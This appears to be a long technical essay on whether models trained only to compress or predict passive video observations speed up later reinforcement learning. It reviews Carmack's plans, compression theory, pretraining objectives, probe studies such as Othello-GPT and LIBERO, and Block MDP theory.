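# Learning from passive observation: does a model trained only to compress what it sees help later reinforcement learning?

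## The hypothesis and how it can be tested

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and it usually takes a great many trials. Researchers who train agents to play Atari games from the screen image alone commonly allow 200 million frames per game, more than a month of continuous play, to reach a standard that a person can match in about an hour. Some of that gap presumably comes from what people know before they start playing, such as that objects move smoothly or that a ball still exists when it disappears behind a wall. One hypothesis is that a model could pick up this kind of knowledge by watching. It would learn to remember, compress or predict a stream of observations, with no rewards and no record of actions, and what it learned would speed up later learning from reward.

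John Carmack, who founded the company behind Doom and Quake, started his AI company Keen Technologies with a version of this idea. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* (early 2023), he described most of his work as running simulations "through watching lots of television and playing various video games", and said he did not know how perceiving the world and acting in it come together. Keen Technologies' *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025) describe his plan more fully. An agent would learn passively from television, with a moving centre of attention instead of taking in the whole frame at once. Once it understood object permanence (that things continue to exist while out of sight), it should find it much easier to understand what is happening in a video game. Carmack also imagined an endless "video wall" of passive and interactive content that the agent would explore out of curiosity.

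Carmack then postponed work on passive video. His list of missteps includes the entry "Video can wait", where he explains that playing several games already raises plenty of fundamental problems without it. He gave much the same reason for staying with Atari when people suggested Pokémon or Minecraft. He was choosing what to work on first, and he reports no experiment in which watching television failed to help an agent learn games faster. Keen's next publication, *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), also leaves out passive video. It describes a robot that moves a real joystick while a camera films the screen, and its agent starts untrained and learns from reward alone.

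The closest thing to negative evidence in Carmack's material concerns still pictures. He twice replaced his small image network with a large one of the kind that excels at classifying photographs, and the agent played worse both times. His slides, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, attribute this to poor transfer from ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photos. But learning to name the object in a photograph is very different from learning to predict the next moment of a film, so the result is only weak evidence against the television plan.

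A more fundamental challenge comes from Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning and worked at Keen until July 2026. In *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, Constantin (2026) reports his view that intelligence comes from run-time experience, and that distilling a clean, human-curated dataset is no substitute. Television falls somewhere between the two, because it arrives in time order, as experience does, but the viewer can't control the camera or affect what comes next.

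### The terms

Keen's robot illustrates the basic terms. At each moment the agent receives an **observation**, here a camera image shrunk to 128 × 128 pixels with three colour values each, or 49,152 numbers in total. It chooses an **action**, one of eighteen combinations of joystick direction and fire button. It also receives a **reward**, which in this set-up is occasionally 1 or −1 and otherwise 0. Its **policy** is the rule that picks an action based on what the agent has observed so far.

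Rewards often come long after the actions that earned them, so the agent has to look further ahead than the next frame. What it tries to maximise is the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ·rₜ₊₂ + γ²·rₜ₊₃ + …

Javed and colleagues set the discount γ to 0.99 per frame at 30 frames a second, so a point 69 frames (2.3 seconds) away counts about half as much as a point now. The **value** of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there on under its policy. Many agents, including this one, estimate the value of each possible action and usually take the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally make a random move to see what happens.

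An image may not show the whole situation in a game. In Breakout, where the player bats a ball at a wall of bricks, the next move depends on the ball's position and velocity, the paddle's position and which bricks remain. This underlying situation is the **latent state**. A single frame does not show the ball's velocity, and it can omit objects that are still in the game because old Atari hardware makes some of them flicker. An **encoder** is the part of the network that turns an observation into a shorter list of numbers, its representation, which ideally comes close to the latent state. A **world model** is a learned model that predicts how observations or latent states will change. If it also takes actions as input, an agent can use it to try out moves before making them for real.

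A full record of play is a repeating sequence of observation, action and reward. **Passive data** keeps only the observations, as an **observation stream** x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. A model can still learn from this stream that balls bounce off walls, but it gets no direct evidence that a push on the joystick moved the paddle.

### Compression and prediction

A lossless compressor replaces data with a shorter code from which a decoder can restore the original exactly. There are few short codes to go round, so they have to go to the common cases and the long ones to the rare cases. Claude Shannon established in 1948 how far this can go. If a model assigns the next observation a probability p, an ideal code spends −log₂ p bits on it. Over a whole stream the costs add up:

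code length = the sum over t of −log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A ball bounces between the left (L) and right (R) halves of a screen, producing the stream L R L R L R L R. A model that has learned nothing gives each half a probability of 0.5 every time, so it needs 1 bit to encode each observation and 8 bits for the whole stream. A second model has learned that the ball changes sides nine times in ten. It still needs 1 bit for the first observation, but only −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits for each of the seven changes, for a total of about 2.1. If the ball stalls once, giving L R L R R L R L, the stall takes −log₂ 0.1 = 3.3 bits to encode and the total rises to 5.2, which is still below 8.

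Overconfidence also lengthens the code. Suppose the ball changes sides 90 per cent of the time. A model that gives this a probability of 0.9 uses 0.47 bits per step on average, while a model that gives it 0.99 uses 0.68, because each stall takes 6.6 bits to encode. The code is shortest when the model's probabilities match the real ones, so training a model to compress also trains it to predict accurately.

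Arithmetic coding turns such probabilities into a string of bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the slice for the symbol that occurred, divides that slice in the same way, and repeats until the stream ends. Then it writes, in binary, a number inside the last slice. A likely stream leaves a wide slice, which takes few digits to identify. For the ball that never stalls, the final width is 0.5 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.24, and −log₂ 0.24 gives the same 2.1 bits. The decoder runs the same model, makes the same divisions and reads off the symbols. Rounding adds less than two bits to the message, however long it is.

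Developers train a language model to predict the next token by minimising the average code length, so ordinary language-model training is training to compress. Video models often minimise the squared difference between predicted and actual pixels instead. This is still a code length if one assumes the errors follow a bell curve of fixed width, because the number of bits needed to correct an error then grows with the error's square.

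A decoder needs the model as well as the code, so a full accounting of compressed size includes the model itself. In Delétang and colleagues' experiments, the language model Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent of its size if its weights were left out, but the result was fourteen times larger than the original file when they were included. A model that compresses one kind of data well may also compress another badly. A small network that the same team trained only on Wikipedia text compressed text to 31 per cent of its size but expanded patches of photographs to 194 per cent. Chinchilla, a far larger model also trained mostly on text, compressed photographs to 43 per cent, better than the PNG image format at 58.5. Scale and variety of data evidently make a difference, but none of these experiments tested whether compression helps a model learn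 to act.

### Schmidhuber's argument

Jürgen Schmidhuber claimed in 1991, in *Learning Unambiguous Reduced Sequence Descriptions*, that compression should help reinforcement learning. He trained a recurrent network (one with an internal memory) to predict its next input. Correctly predicted inputs carried no new information, so he passed only the ones it failed to predict, with their times, to a second network that worked on a slower timescale. The shortened history loses no information, and Schmidhuber expected it to make later supervised or reinforcement learning easier.

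Schmidhuber's experiments tested whether the system could predict sequences and tell them apart, but did not test reinforcement learning. On a task with 20 steps between related events, conventional recurrent training made no progress in more than a million training sequences, while the two-network system usually needed fewer than 5,000. This strongly supports history compression as a way to learn long sequences. A year later, in *Learning Complex, Extended Sequences Using the Principle of History Compression*, Schmidhuber (1992) concluded that only unexpected inputs can be relevant. But unexpected inputs can also be useless, like each new frame of static on a television screen, and this is a problem for the hypothesis.

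*On Learning to Think* (Schmidhuber, 2015) gives the fuller argument, which rests on algorithmic information theory. This theory measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Let p and q be programs that solve two different problems, and let K(q | p) be the length of the shortest program that produces q given p. If K(q | p) is much smaller than the length of q, and the short program also runs fast, then a search that favours short programs will find q by using p long before it would find q from scratch. Each extra bit doubles the number of candidates, so a program that is 20 bits shorter cuts the search by a factor of about a million.

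Schmidhuber's example is close to Carmack's plan. A large model M has learned to represent videos of people putting toys into boxes, and a small controller C must learn to make a robot do the same with arms quite unlike human ones. M should contain something useful, perhaps detectors for typical hand and elbow movements, and C may learn much faster by using it than a controller that starts from scratch. The conclusion depends on demanding conditions. M has to contain a lot of information about C's task, C has to be able to find and extract it quickly, and C has to be small compared with M. Neural networks also learn by small adjustments to their weights, not by exhaustive search through programs, so the theorem makes the hypothesis plausible but does not settle it. Schmidhuber's report contains no experiments. In his main proposed system, M receives the agent's actions and rewards as well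 as its observations, so it is not a passive observer. The model in Ha and Schmidhuber's later *World Models* was also trained on recorded actions.

### A two-stage test

The hypothesis can be tested in two stages, as in the toy-box example. First, a model trains on passive data alone. Then an agent that contains the model, or just its encoder, trains with reward for a fixed number of interactions with the environment. A baseline agent that skips the first stage gets the same number of interactions. The passive frames don't count toward this number because the hypothesis is about sample efficiency, meaning how much interaction an agent needs to reach a given score. Psychologists ran much the same comparison on rats that had wandered a maze without reward before food appeared in it.

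The amount of play allowed matters a lot, because with enough of it an agent trained from scratch learns the game anyway, which hides the benefit of a head start. Carmack made this complaint about OpenAI's Gotta Learn Fast, a contest on Sonic the Hedgehog games meant to encourage transfer from earlier play. He said a million steps was plenty to learn without transfer. For his own benchmark, he proposed 400,000 frames per game in each round, a little under two hours of play.

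*Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009), the standard survey of the field, gives the usual measures: the score at the start of reward training, the number of steps to reach a chosen threshold, and the final score. These can disagree. Suppose a pretrained agent reaches 100 points after 100,000 frames and an untrained one after 300,000, and both finish on 120. The pretrained agent needed a third of the play to reach 100 points, but a table of final scores would show no difference. An agent can also start ahead and end behind. Carmack notes that DeepMind's Gato, a single network trained on many tasks at once, learned a new game less well after learning others than from scratch. Whichever measure is used, the experiment needs several runs with different random seeds, because a single lucky or unlucky game can shift the result. One full game of Pitfall!,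 for example, lasts 72,000 frames, almost a fifth of a 400,000-frame budget.

The most important control is a well-tuned agent trained from scratch. If this agent is poorly tuned, pretraining will seem to help when better settings would have helped as much. Carmack required entries to his own benchmark to "at least beat BBF learning from scratch", where BBF is an agent that learns Atari games from unusually little play. A second agent trained from scratch, with exactly the same network as the pretrained one, is also useful because architecture alone can raise or lower scores. Carmack found that widening a network's image filters from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 pixels often made it learn worse, although the larger filter can do everything the smaller one can.

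A decent score on top of frozen pretrained features proves little unless it beats the score on top of a frozen random encoder, whose weights are never trained. Random weights still tend to turn different images into different codes, and a policy can learn which action each code calls for. Carmack points out that even a hash of the pixels, which gives similar images unrelated codes, is enough for learning in a game that always runs identically, but becomes useless with the slightest noise. The test should therefore also include some randomness, commonly through sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action regardless of what the agent chose. Results on Atari 100k, the usual benchmark for learning from little play, come from games without sticky actions.

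The last comparison is with an oracle, an agent that pretrains on the same recordings with the missing actions and rewards restored. Its performance is a rough upper limit on what pretraining on the recordings can achieve. If even the oracle gains nothing over the agent trained from scratch, the recordings contain little that is useful for this task, and a compressor's failure on them is no evidence against compression. If the oracle gains a lot and the compressor a little, the difference comes from the missing actions and rewards or from the compression objective. The limit depends on how the oracle is trained, though. Training on a fixed log of someone else's actions and rewards can go wrong because the agent never tries out its conclusions, and Carmack warns that it can drift into a "coherent fantasy untested by reality".

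The choice of recordings can also decide the outcome. Video of the game the agent will later play is much easier to learn from than broadcast television. Video of an expert also shows the model good play, and a visible score reveals the rewards even if they aren't provided separately.

### Strict and weak versions

The claim that passive observation helps can be strict or weak. The strict hypothesis is that a model trained only to compress its observations, an objective not designed for control, learns things that speed up later reinforcement learning. The weak hypothesis is that some objective on passive data helps. This includes methods that infer the missing actions from video or train a model to recognise which frames are close together in time. Their designers choose these objectives because they expect such information to matter for acting.

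If the strict hypothesis is true, so is the weak one. But the success of a method designed to recover hidden actions is little evidence about whether pure compression works, and the failure of pure compression is not evidence against such methods. Carmack's plan does not fit either hypothesis neatly, because watching television is passive, but an agent that chooses where to look, or which part of a video wall to visit, is already acting.

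The strict version of the hypothesis is more likely to be wrong. Carmack observes that the right move in Breakout depends mostly on the dozen or so pixels that show the ball and the paddle, out of many thousands. But every bit adds equally to code length, whether it describes the ball or the background.

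## What compressing an observation stream keeps and discards

A lossless compressor must record where the ball is in Breakout. Atari agents usually receive frames shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, so this would take only log₂ 7,056 ≈ 13 bits per frame even if the ball jumped about at random. An agent that starts from a pretrained model gets only the encoder's representation, usually a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, from which nobody can rebuild the exact frame. What the representation discards depends on the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes.

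### Rebuilding the frame

The simplest objective is pixel reconstruction. An encoder E turns the frame x into a short code, a decoder D turns the code back into a frame, and training reduces the squared difference between the two frames:

L = ‖x − D(E(x))‖² = the sum over all pixels of (true value − rebuilt value)²

A detail is worth storing only as far as it lowers this sum. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the ball covers 4 pixels, each of which differs from the background by 1. Leaving out the ball adds 4 × 1² = 4 to the sum. An error of e on every pixel adds 7,056 × e², which is also 4 when e = 2/84 ≈ 0.024. That is about six grey levels out of 255, which a viewer would hardly notice. So a model with limited capacity gains as much from a tiny correction to the overall brightness as from including the ball. The brightness takes one number to store and the ball's position takes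 two, so the model may well drop the ball first.

A similar pattern holds for photographs. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024), autoencoders (networks trained to reconstruct their input) first learned the directions in which images vary most. They learned the low-variance content, which was more useful for recognising objects, only after long training. The loss of small details therefore also depends on the size of the code and the length of training.

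Masked reconstruction makes copying impossible. The model receives only some patches of an image or video and has to fill in the rest:

L = the sum over hidden patches i of ‖xᵢ − D(E(visible patches))ᵢ‖²

Predicting hidden patches rewards knowledge of how the parts of a scene fit together, such as where an arm continues after it passes behind a hidden patch. VideoMAE, a widely used video encoder, is trained this way. The mask usually has to cover the same place in every frame, because otherwise the model can copy the hidden content from an earlier frame. But a ball inside a hidden patch still counts for only 4.

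### Predicting the next frame

A model that only rebuilds single frames has no reason to store the ball's velocity. Forward prediction supplies a reason:

L = ‖xₜ₊₁ − f(x₁, …, xₜ)‖²

If the ball moves by its own width every frame, predicting that it stays where it was gives an error of 8, because the ball is missing from one place and wrongly present in another. Leaving the ball out gives an error of 4, and putting it in the right place gives an error of 0. A model needs the ball's velocity to do better than leaving the ball out.

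The model is less likely to keep objects it can't predict. Squared error is lowest when the model predicts the average of all possible futures. If a 4-pixel object is equally likely to appear in n separate places, the best prediction is a faint copy, with brightness 1/n, in each of them. The average error is then 4(1 − 1/n). With two places, this is 2, compared with 4 for guessing one place at full brightness. With twenty places, it is 3.8, and leaving the object out gives 4, so representing the object barely reduces the error. In Breakout, the paddle is hard to predict because passive data leaves out the player's moves.

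In *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games*, Oh et al. (2015) trained networks to predict Atari frames from past frames and the joystick action. The networks had difficulty with small objects such as the bullets in Space Invaders, which the team explained by the small squared error that a missing bullet causes. A version trained without the action failed to predict the object under the player's control. Because that object fills so little of the screen, the version's pixel error was not much higher, except in Seaquest.

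A model can lose small objects or keep them. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019), bullets in Atlantis and Battle Zone tended to disappear from the models' predictions, but the models for Pong and Breakout sometimes predicted every future pixel correctly, including those of the ball.

Predicted frames can look right even when a few of them cause most of the error in the predicted return. Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, had Atari world models imagine 60 steps of play from recorded actions and compared the imagined return with the real one. They then replaced selected parts of the imagined sequence with the real frames. Replacing the moments around a reward or the end of a game removed a median of 70 per cent of the error in the return. Replacing the same number of moments, chosen for their large pixel error, removed 15 per cent, slightly less than replacing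 random moments did. By the usual measures, the models predicted the frames at rewards as accurately as any others.

Part of the trouble is that a model trained with squared error predicts the average of the possible next frames. Liu and Tang also trained a diffusion model, which draws one possible frame instead. On Freeway, the share of rewards that appeared at the right step rose from 9 per cent with squared error to 94 per cent with diffusion. On Breakout it rose only from 7 to 23 per cent. All these models received the actions, so missing actions can't explain the failures. A passive model would have the added handicap of not seeing the actions.

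### Telling real pairs from false ones

Temporal contrastive learning does without a decoder. The encoder turns each frame into a representation z, and training raises a similarity score s for pairs of frames that really occurred k steps apart, while lowering it for mismatched pairs:

L = −log [ exp s(zₜ, zₜ₊ₖ) / Σⱼ exp s(zₜ, zⱼ) ]

The sum runs over the real later frame and a set of decoys. This objective rewards only information that separates the real frame from the decoys. Picking one frame out of 256 takes 8 bits of information, so once an encoder captures 8 suitable bits, training gives it little incentive to capture more.

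The choice of decoys therefore strongly affects what the encoder learns. If they come from other videos, the colour of the room may be enough to identify the real frame, and the encoder can ignore everything that moves. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) reports this failure in two architectures, on simulated and experimental recordings. Taking the decoys from the same recording fixed this, because the background is then identical and no longer helps. This could still fail in a video game, where an on-screen timer identifies every frame without any information about the play.

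### Predicting representations

The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) also avoids pixels. It predicts the representation of one part of the input from the representation of another. V-JEPA, the video version from Meta, hides about 90 per cent of a clip. Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, start from the loss

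L = ‖P(E(x), Δ) − E(y)‖₁

where x is the visible part, y the hidden part, Δ the position of the hidden part and P a predictor network. The double bars with a 1 stand for the sum of absolute differences. As written, this has a useless solution. If the encoder gives the same output for every input, the prediction is always perfect. V-JEPA avoids this collapse by computing the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and by not adjusting that copy to make the target easier to predict. *LeVJEPA* (2026) drops both devices and adds a term that forces the representations to follow a set distribution, which a constant output would violate.

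In pixel space, omitting the ball always adds 4 to the error. In representation space, the error depends on how much the encoder lets the ball change the representation. The encoder can leave out static and flickering leaves, which a pixel model must try to draw, but it can also leave out the ball. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) describes a test with a moving dot in front of various distracting backgrounds. When the background noise changed at every step, JEPA encoders located the dot at least as well as reconstruction models did. When the noise stayed fixed, they failed to locate it. A fixed background is easy to predict, and because it differs between videos, encoding it also satisfies the loss terms that prevent collapse.

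*H-JEPA* (2026) extends this argument to predictable background movement, such as a clock or a fan. Such movement is exogenous noise, meaning change in the observations that follows its own pattern and that the agent's actions do not affect. The proposed remedy is an extra training term that recovers the action from two successive representations, but passive data does not include the actions this term needs. Averaging can also still occur with learned representations. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) shows algebraically that, with squared error, a model that is unsure which way the representation will move does best to predict a smaller movement.

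Bardes and colleagues trained the same network to predict either pixels or representations, using the same two million videos and the same masks. They then froze the encoder's weights and trained a classifier on top. It recognised 73.7 per cent of the actions in Kinetics clips when the encoder had been trained on representations, and 68.6 per cent when it had been trained on pixels. On Something-Something, where the answer depends on motion, the scores were 66.2 and 66.0 per cent. When the team let the encoder's weights change during training on Kinetics, the scores there were 85.6 and 85.4 per cent. So representation targets mainly helped with recognising appearance and with frozen encoders. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) also gives theoretical reasons to prefer representation targets when irrelevant detail is strong.

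### Which encoders retain the action?

Naming the action in a clip is very different from controlling an agent. A closer test is whether the representation shows what the agent did. *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (Yeom, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to ten encoders on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated robot-arm tasks. Each action is seven numbers: three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

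The researchers used a probe, a small model trained on a frozen representation to test what information it contains. The probe predicted the robot's action from the encoder's features. It was trained on 400 episodes from ten tasks and tested on 200 episodes from four new tasks. The score is R², where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average action, and a negative score is worse than that. The researchers then fine-tuned most of the encoders as part of an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that led from one observation to the next, and repeated the test with a fresh probe. They instead trained two of the models, DIFF and Dreamer 4, from scratch with and without the action-prediction term.

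| Encoder | Training objective | R² without action training | R² with action training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE | fill in hidden pixels of video | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | predict representations of hidden video | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| DIFF | generate the next frame of LIBERO video | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| LAPA | infer codes for unrecorded actions in robot video | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| V-JEPA 2 | predict representations of hidden video | 0.40 | 0.84 |
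| SigLIP 2 | match images to captions | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Web-DINO | learn from single images without labels | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Dreamer 4 (unofficial copy) | predict latent states of LIBERO video | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Cosmos-1 tokenizer | rebuild images | −0.36 | −0.29 |
| SDXL VAE | rebuild images | −0.55 | −0.41 |

The two autoencoders, Cosmos-1 and SDXL, reproduce images with high fidelity but scored below zero, so fidelity evidently did not help. The table doesn't show that pixel targets caused the low scores, because VideoMAE also trains on pixels and had the best score of any model without action training. Scores differ more clearly between models trained on video and models trained on single images, which fits the velocity arithmetic above. Even this pattern is tentative, because the encoders also differ in size, architecture and training data.

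The scores of 0.40 to 0.46 also depend on the choice of test tasks. When Yeom and colleagues tested frozen encoders on all 26 held-out tasks, VideoMAE fell from 0.472 to −0.186 and V-JEPA 2 fell from 0.449 to −0.006, which is indistinguishable from a constant guess. The probe was trained on only ten tasks, which may explain part of the drop. Still, it could not reliably decode the robot's actions from frozen video features across tasks.

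The large gains in the last column come from training with recorded actions, so they are not evidence for passive learning. As a control, the team fine-tuned V-JEPA 2 again with the actions shuffled among moments of the same task, which kept the videos and the overall mix of actions the same but gave each transition the wrong label. On the four-task set, R² was 0.86 with the true actions, 0.18 with shuffled actions and 0.46 without fine-tuning. The corresponding values for VideoMAE were 0.83, 0.42 and 0.51. Extra exposure to robot video did not help by itself, and wrong labels lowered R². True labels also gave better results than shuffled ones over all 26 tasks.

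One result favours passive training. Yeom and colleagues trained two versions of DIFF that differed only in whether the model received the robot's actions as input. The version without action inputs retained more information about the actions in its features (R² of 0.26 against −0.32), likely because a model that receives the actions separately doesn't need to infer them from the images.

The ranking also changed on CALVIN, another robot benchmark, where Yeom and colleagues tested only encoders already fine-tuned on actions. The image encoders Web-DINO and SigLIP 2 scored 0.81 and 0.77, close to the video encoders' 0.80 to 0.88. CALVIN uses four fixed table scenes, so a single image may reveal what the robot is about to do. The team checked whether LIBERO's smaller probe-training set explained the difference, but eight times more data raised Web-DINO's LIBERO score only from 0.16 to 0.37.

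Encoders with higher probe scores did not reliably produce better robot policies. Yeom and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5, a large robot policy, on demonstrations, with an extra loss that made it predict the features of one of these encoders. Over a set of altered LIBERO tasks, success ranged from 65.0 to 69.0 per cent, compared with 68.7 per cent for π0.5 without the extra loss. The extra loss seemed to help when objects were moved in long tasks, where success rose from 8 per cent to 23 or 24. However, untrained or shuffled targets already gave 14 or 15 per cent, and the gain from the V-JEPA 2 target disappeared when that target was weighted more heavily. These policies learned from demonstrations, so the effect on learning from reward remains open.

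### Knowledge that nobody asked for

Carmack hoped that an agent would learn object permanence from television. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA for this with a method from infant psychology. Infants look longer at events that violate their expectations, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The team measured surprise as the distance between the model's predicted representation of the coming frames and their actual representation. When two videos differ in one impossible event, surprise should be higher for the video that contains it.

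V-JEPA picked the right video 98 per cent of the time on the IntPhys benchmark, where untrained networks scored close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. It scored 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab. Training on as little as 128 hours of video was enough to beat chance. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored barely above untrained networks, although it also differed from V-JEPA in its training data and masks. A version of V-JEPA trained only on instructional videos from the internet clearly succeeded on object permanence, scoring 86, 71 and 72 per cent on the three benchmarks. It showed no significant gain on gravity or solidity in InfLevel-lab, or on colour constancy, solidity or collisions in GRASP, and collisions are most of what happens in Breakout.

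These results are good evidence for the first half of the hypothesis, that passive training on ordinary video produces knowledge of the world. But the test is lenient, because the model only has to be more surprised by one video than by another, and Garrido and colleagues chose the video context length that gave the best score for each model and property.

A board game allows a more exact test because the hidden state is known. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to predict the next move in 20 million random games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opposing discs they trap. In contrast to training on video, the model received the moves but never the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. The rate was 0.02 per cent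 when a quarter of all possible games was missing from the training data, so the model could not have relied on memorised games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to recover the contents of each square from the model's internal activations. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, was wrong on more than 20 per cent of squares, little better than a probe on an untrained network. A small neural network was wrong on only 1.7 per cent at the best layer, against about 26 per cent on an untrained network. To test whether the model used the board information in its activations, they changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors in the set of legal moves, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had not changed. The method worked even on boards that no legal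 game could produce.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the representation is simpler than this suggests, because a linear probe works well when it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, instead of by colour. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found the board layout in seven other language models, with accuracy up to 99 per cent.

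### From prediction to new tasks

Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board to predict legal moves, the task it trained on. For passive observation to help later reinforcement learning, what a model learns must also be useful for a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of transfer directly in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planetary positions with an R² above 0.9999. Then they fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on a planet, which follows from the masses and the distance by Newton's law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r².

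The force predictions were poor. A search for a formula that fitted them produced a different one for each sample of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A comparison model that started from the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law each time. The transformer had learned to extend orbits very accurately but had not learned a general representation of force that fine-tuning could use.

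The task may explain part of the failure. A planet's mass cancels out of its own acceleration, so its path contains almost no information about m₂, although the force is proportional to m₂. Compression can't recover information missing from the observation stream. This explanation is weaker for our own solar system, where each planet has a single mass that the model could learn from examples, but its force predictions were poor there too.

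The same team also tested Othello. They fine-tuned models on small made-up tasks whose answers depended only on the board. They then checked whether two game records that lead to the same board got the same answer, and whether records that lead to different boards got different ones. On the first measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer scored 0.70 with or without pretraining. On the second, pretraining lowered its score from 0.84 to 0.62. The models tended to lump together different boards that allow the same next moves. Telling such boards apart does not help a model predict legal moves, which is its training objective.

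Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the orbit model's design was at fault. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting code, so the model had to learn from scratch which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the model received. With two, which is all that Newton's laws require, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. With 100, the force was harder to recover (R² about 0.9), and the model instead encoded the shape of the ellipse (0.998), which is how Kepler described orbits.

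This supports passive learning less than it seems. The model with the longer view made more accurate predictions, so an objective that rewards only prediction would favour Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces. Liu and colleagues got Newton's version by restricting the model, and someone who already knew the physics chose the restriction. They also measured what a probe could read, and did not repeat the transfer test.

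### Why a readable fact can go unused

A probe can show that information is present in a model, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the model may not use it in later computation. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on a language model's final layer recovered the correct answer to 74 per cent of the questions the model had just answered wrongly. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that relations between concepts were often easy to read out in Qwen3 14B, but altering them had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted.

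An agent that trains new layers on a pretrained encoder could in principle learn to use any information a probe can find, but this takes a lot of experience. The Othello probe received the correct contents of the board for every position in its training set, whereas an agent playing Pong gets only one reward at the end of each rally and has to discover from those rewards that the ball's position matters.

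The scale of the information matters too. Suppose one number in the representation describes the background and varies by about 1, while another gives the ball's position but varies by only 0.01. A linear layer trained by gradient descent learns to use a feature at a rate proportional to the square of the feature's size, so the ball's position takes about 10,000 times as many steps. Rescaling each number fixes this if one number encodes only the ball's position, but the problem is harder to fix if the position is spread thinly over hundreds of numbers that mostly describe the background. A probe with plenty of labels and training time can still recover the position.

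A learner also has to choose which information in the representation to use. Vafa and colleagues point out that a representation may support several different descriptions of the state, and a standard probe can't show which of them the model relies on. If the background happens to correlate with reward in the first hundred games, an agent may learn to rely on the background even though the representation also encodes the ball's position.

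## When observation alone is enough in theory, and when it is not

In the work described so far, whether an encoder keeps the ball or the background has depended on the loss function, the size of the code and the choice of recordings. In *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) proved that, under certain assumptions, an encoder trained on enough video will keep what an agent needs if the noise in each frame is independent of the noise in other frames, like static on a television. They also proved that no amount of video guarantees a compact and useful encoder when the background moves in a pattern of its own, like geese crossing a park, even in games where recordings that include actions would guarantee one.

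### Games with hidden states

The analysis starts from a **Block MDP**. An MDP (Markov decision process) is the standard mathematical model of a game in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action. In a Block MDP, each episode lasts H steps, and at each step the game is in one of S latent states s, which the agent never sees. Instead, the agent sees an observation x drawn from a distribution q(x | s). It picks one of A actions a and receives a reward R(s, a) between 0 and 1, and the game moves to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a).

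If two different states never produce the same observation, then a perfect encoder φ* exists that maps every observation to its state. A single Breakout frame violates this condition because it does not show the ball's velocity, but a stack of a few consecutive frames nearly meets it.

Suppose static covers the Breakout screen. An agent that treats each distinct image as a separate state will almost never see the same state twice. With φ*, it could replace each image with a state number and learn using a table with one entry for each state-action pair. Table-based learning is well understood, and the number of episodes it needs grows only polynomially with S, A and H.

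An **Ex-Block MDP** adds exogenous noise as a second hidden variable, ξ, with its own transition rule, T(ξ′ | ξ). The noise does not affect the state or the true reward, but each observation depends on both s and ξ. In an outdoor scene, ξ might include the geese, the leaves and the lighting. An alien in Space Invaders belongs to s because it can shoot the player, even though the player does not steer it.

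The static in one frame gives no information about the next frame, but the position of a goose does, so a predictive model gains something by storing that position.

### The assumptions

The positive result requires videos that cover the game, meaning that any state some policy can reach at a given step appears at that step in at least a fraction η of them. The recorded players must also be noise-free, meaning that their actions depend on the state and not on the noise: π(a | x) = π(a | φ*(x)). Misra and colleagues find both conditions plausible for game video, because there is a lot of it and a human player is unlikely to turn left because some leaves moved. The players do not have to attempt the later task. Covering long games takes much more video, though. The number of videos in the proof grows with 1/η⁴, so if a tenth as many players reach a level, covering it can require 10,000 times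 as much video.

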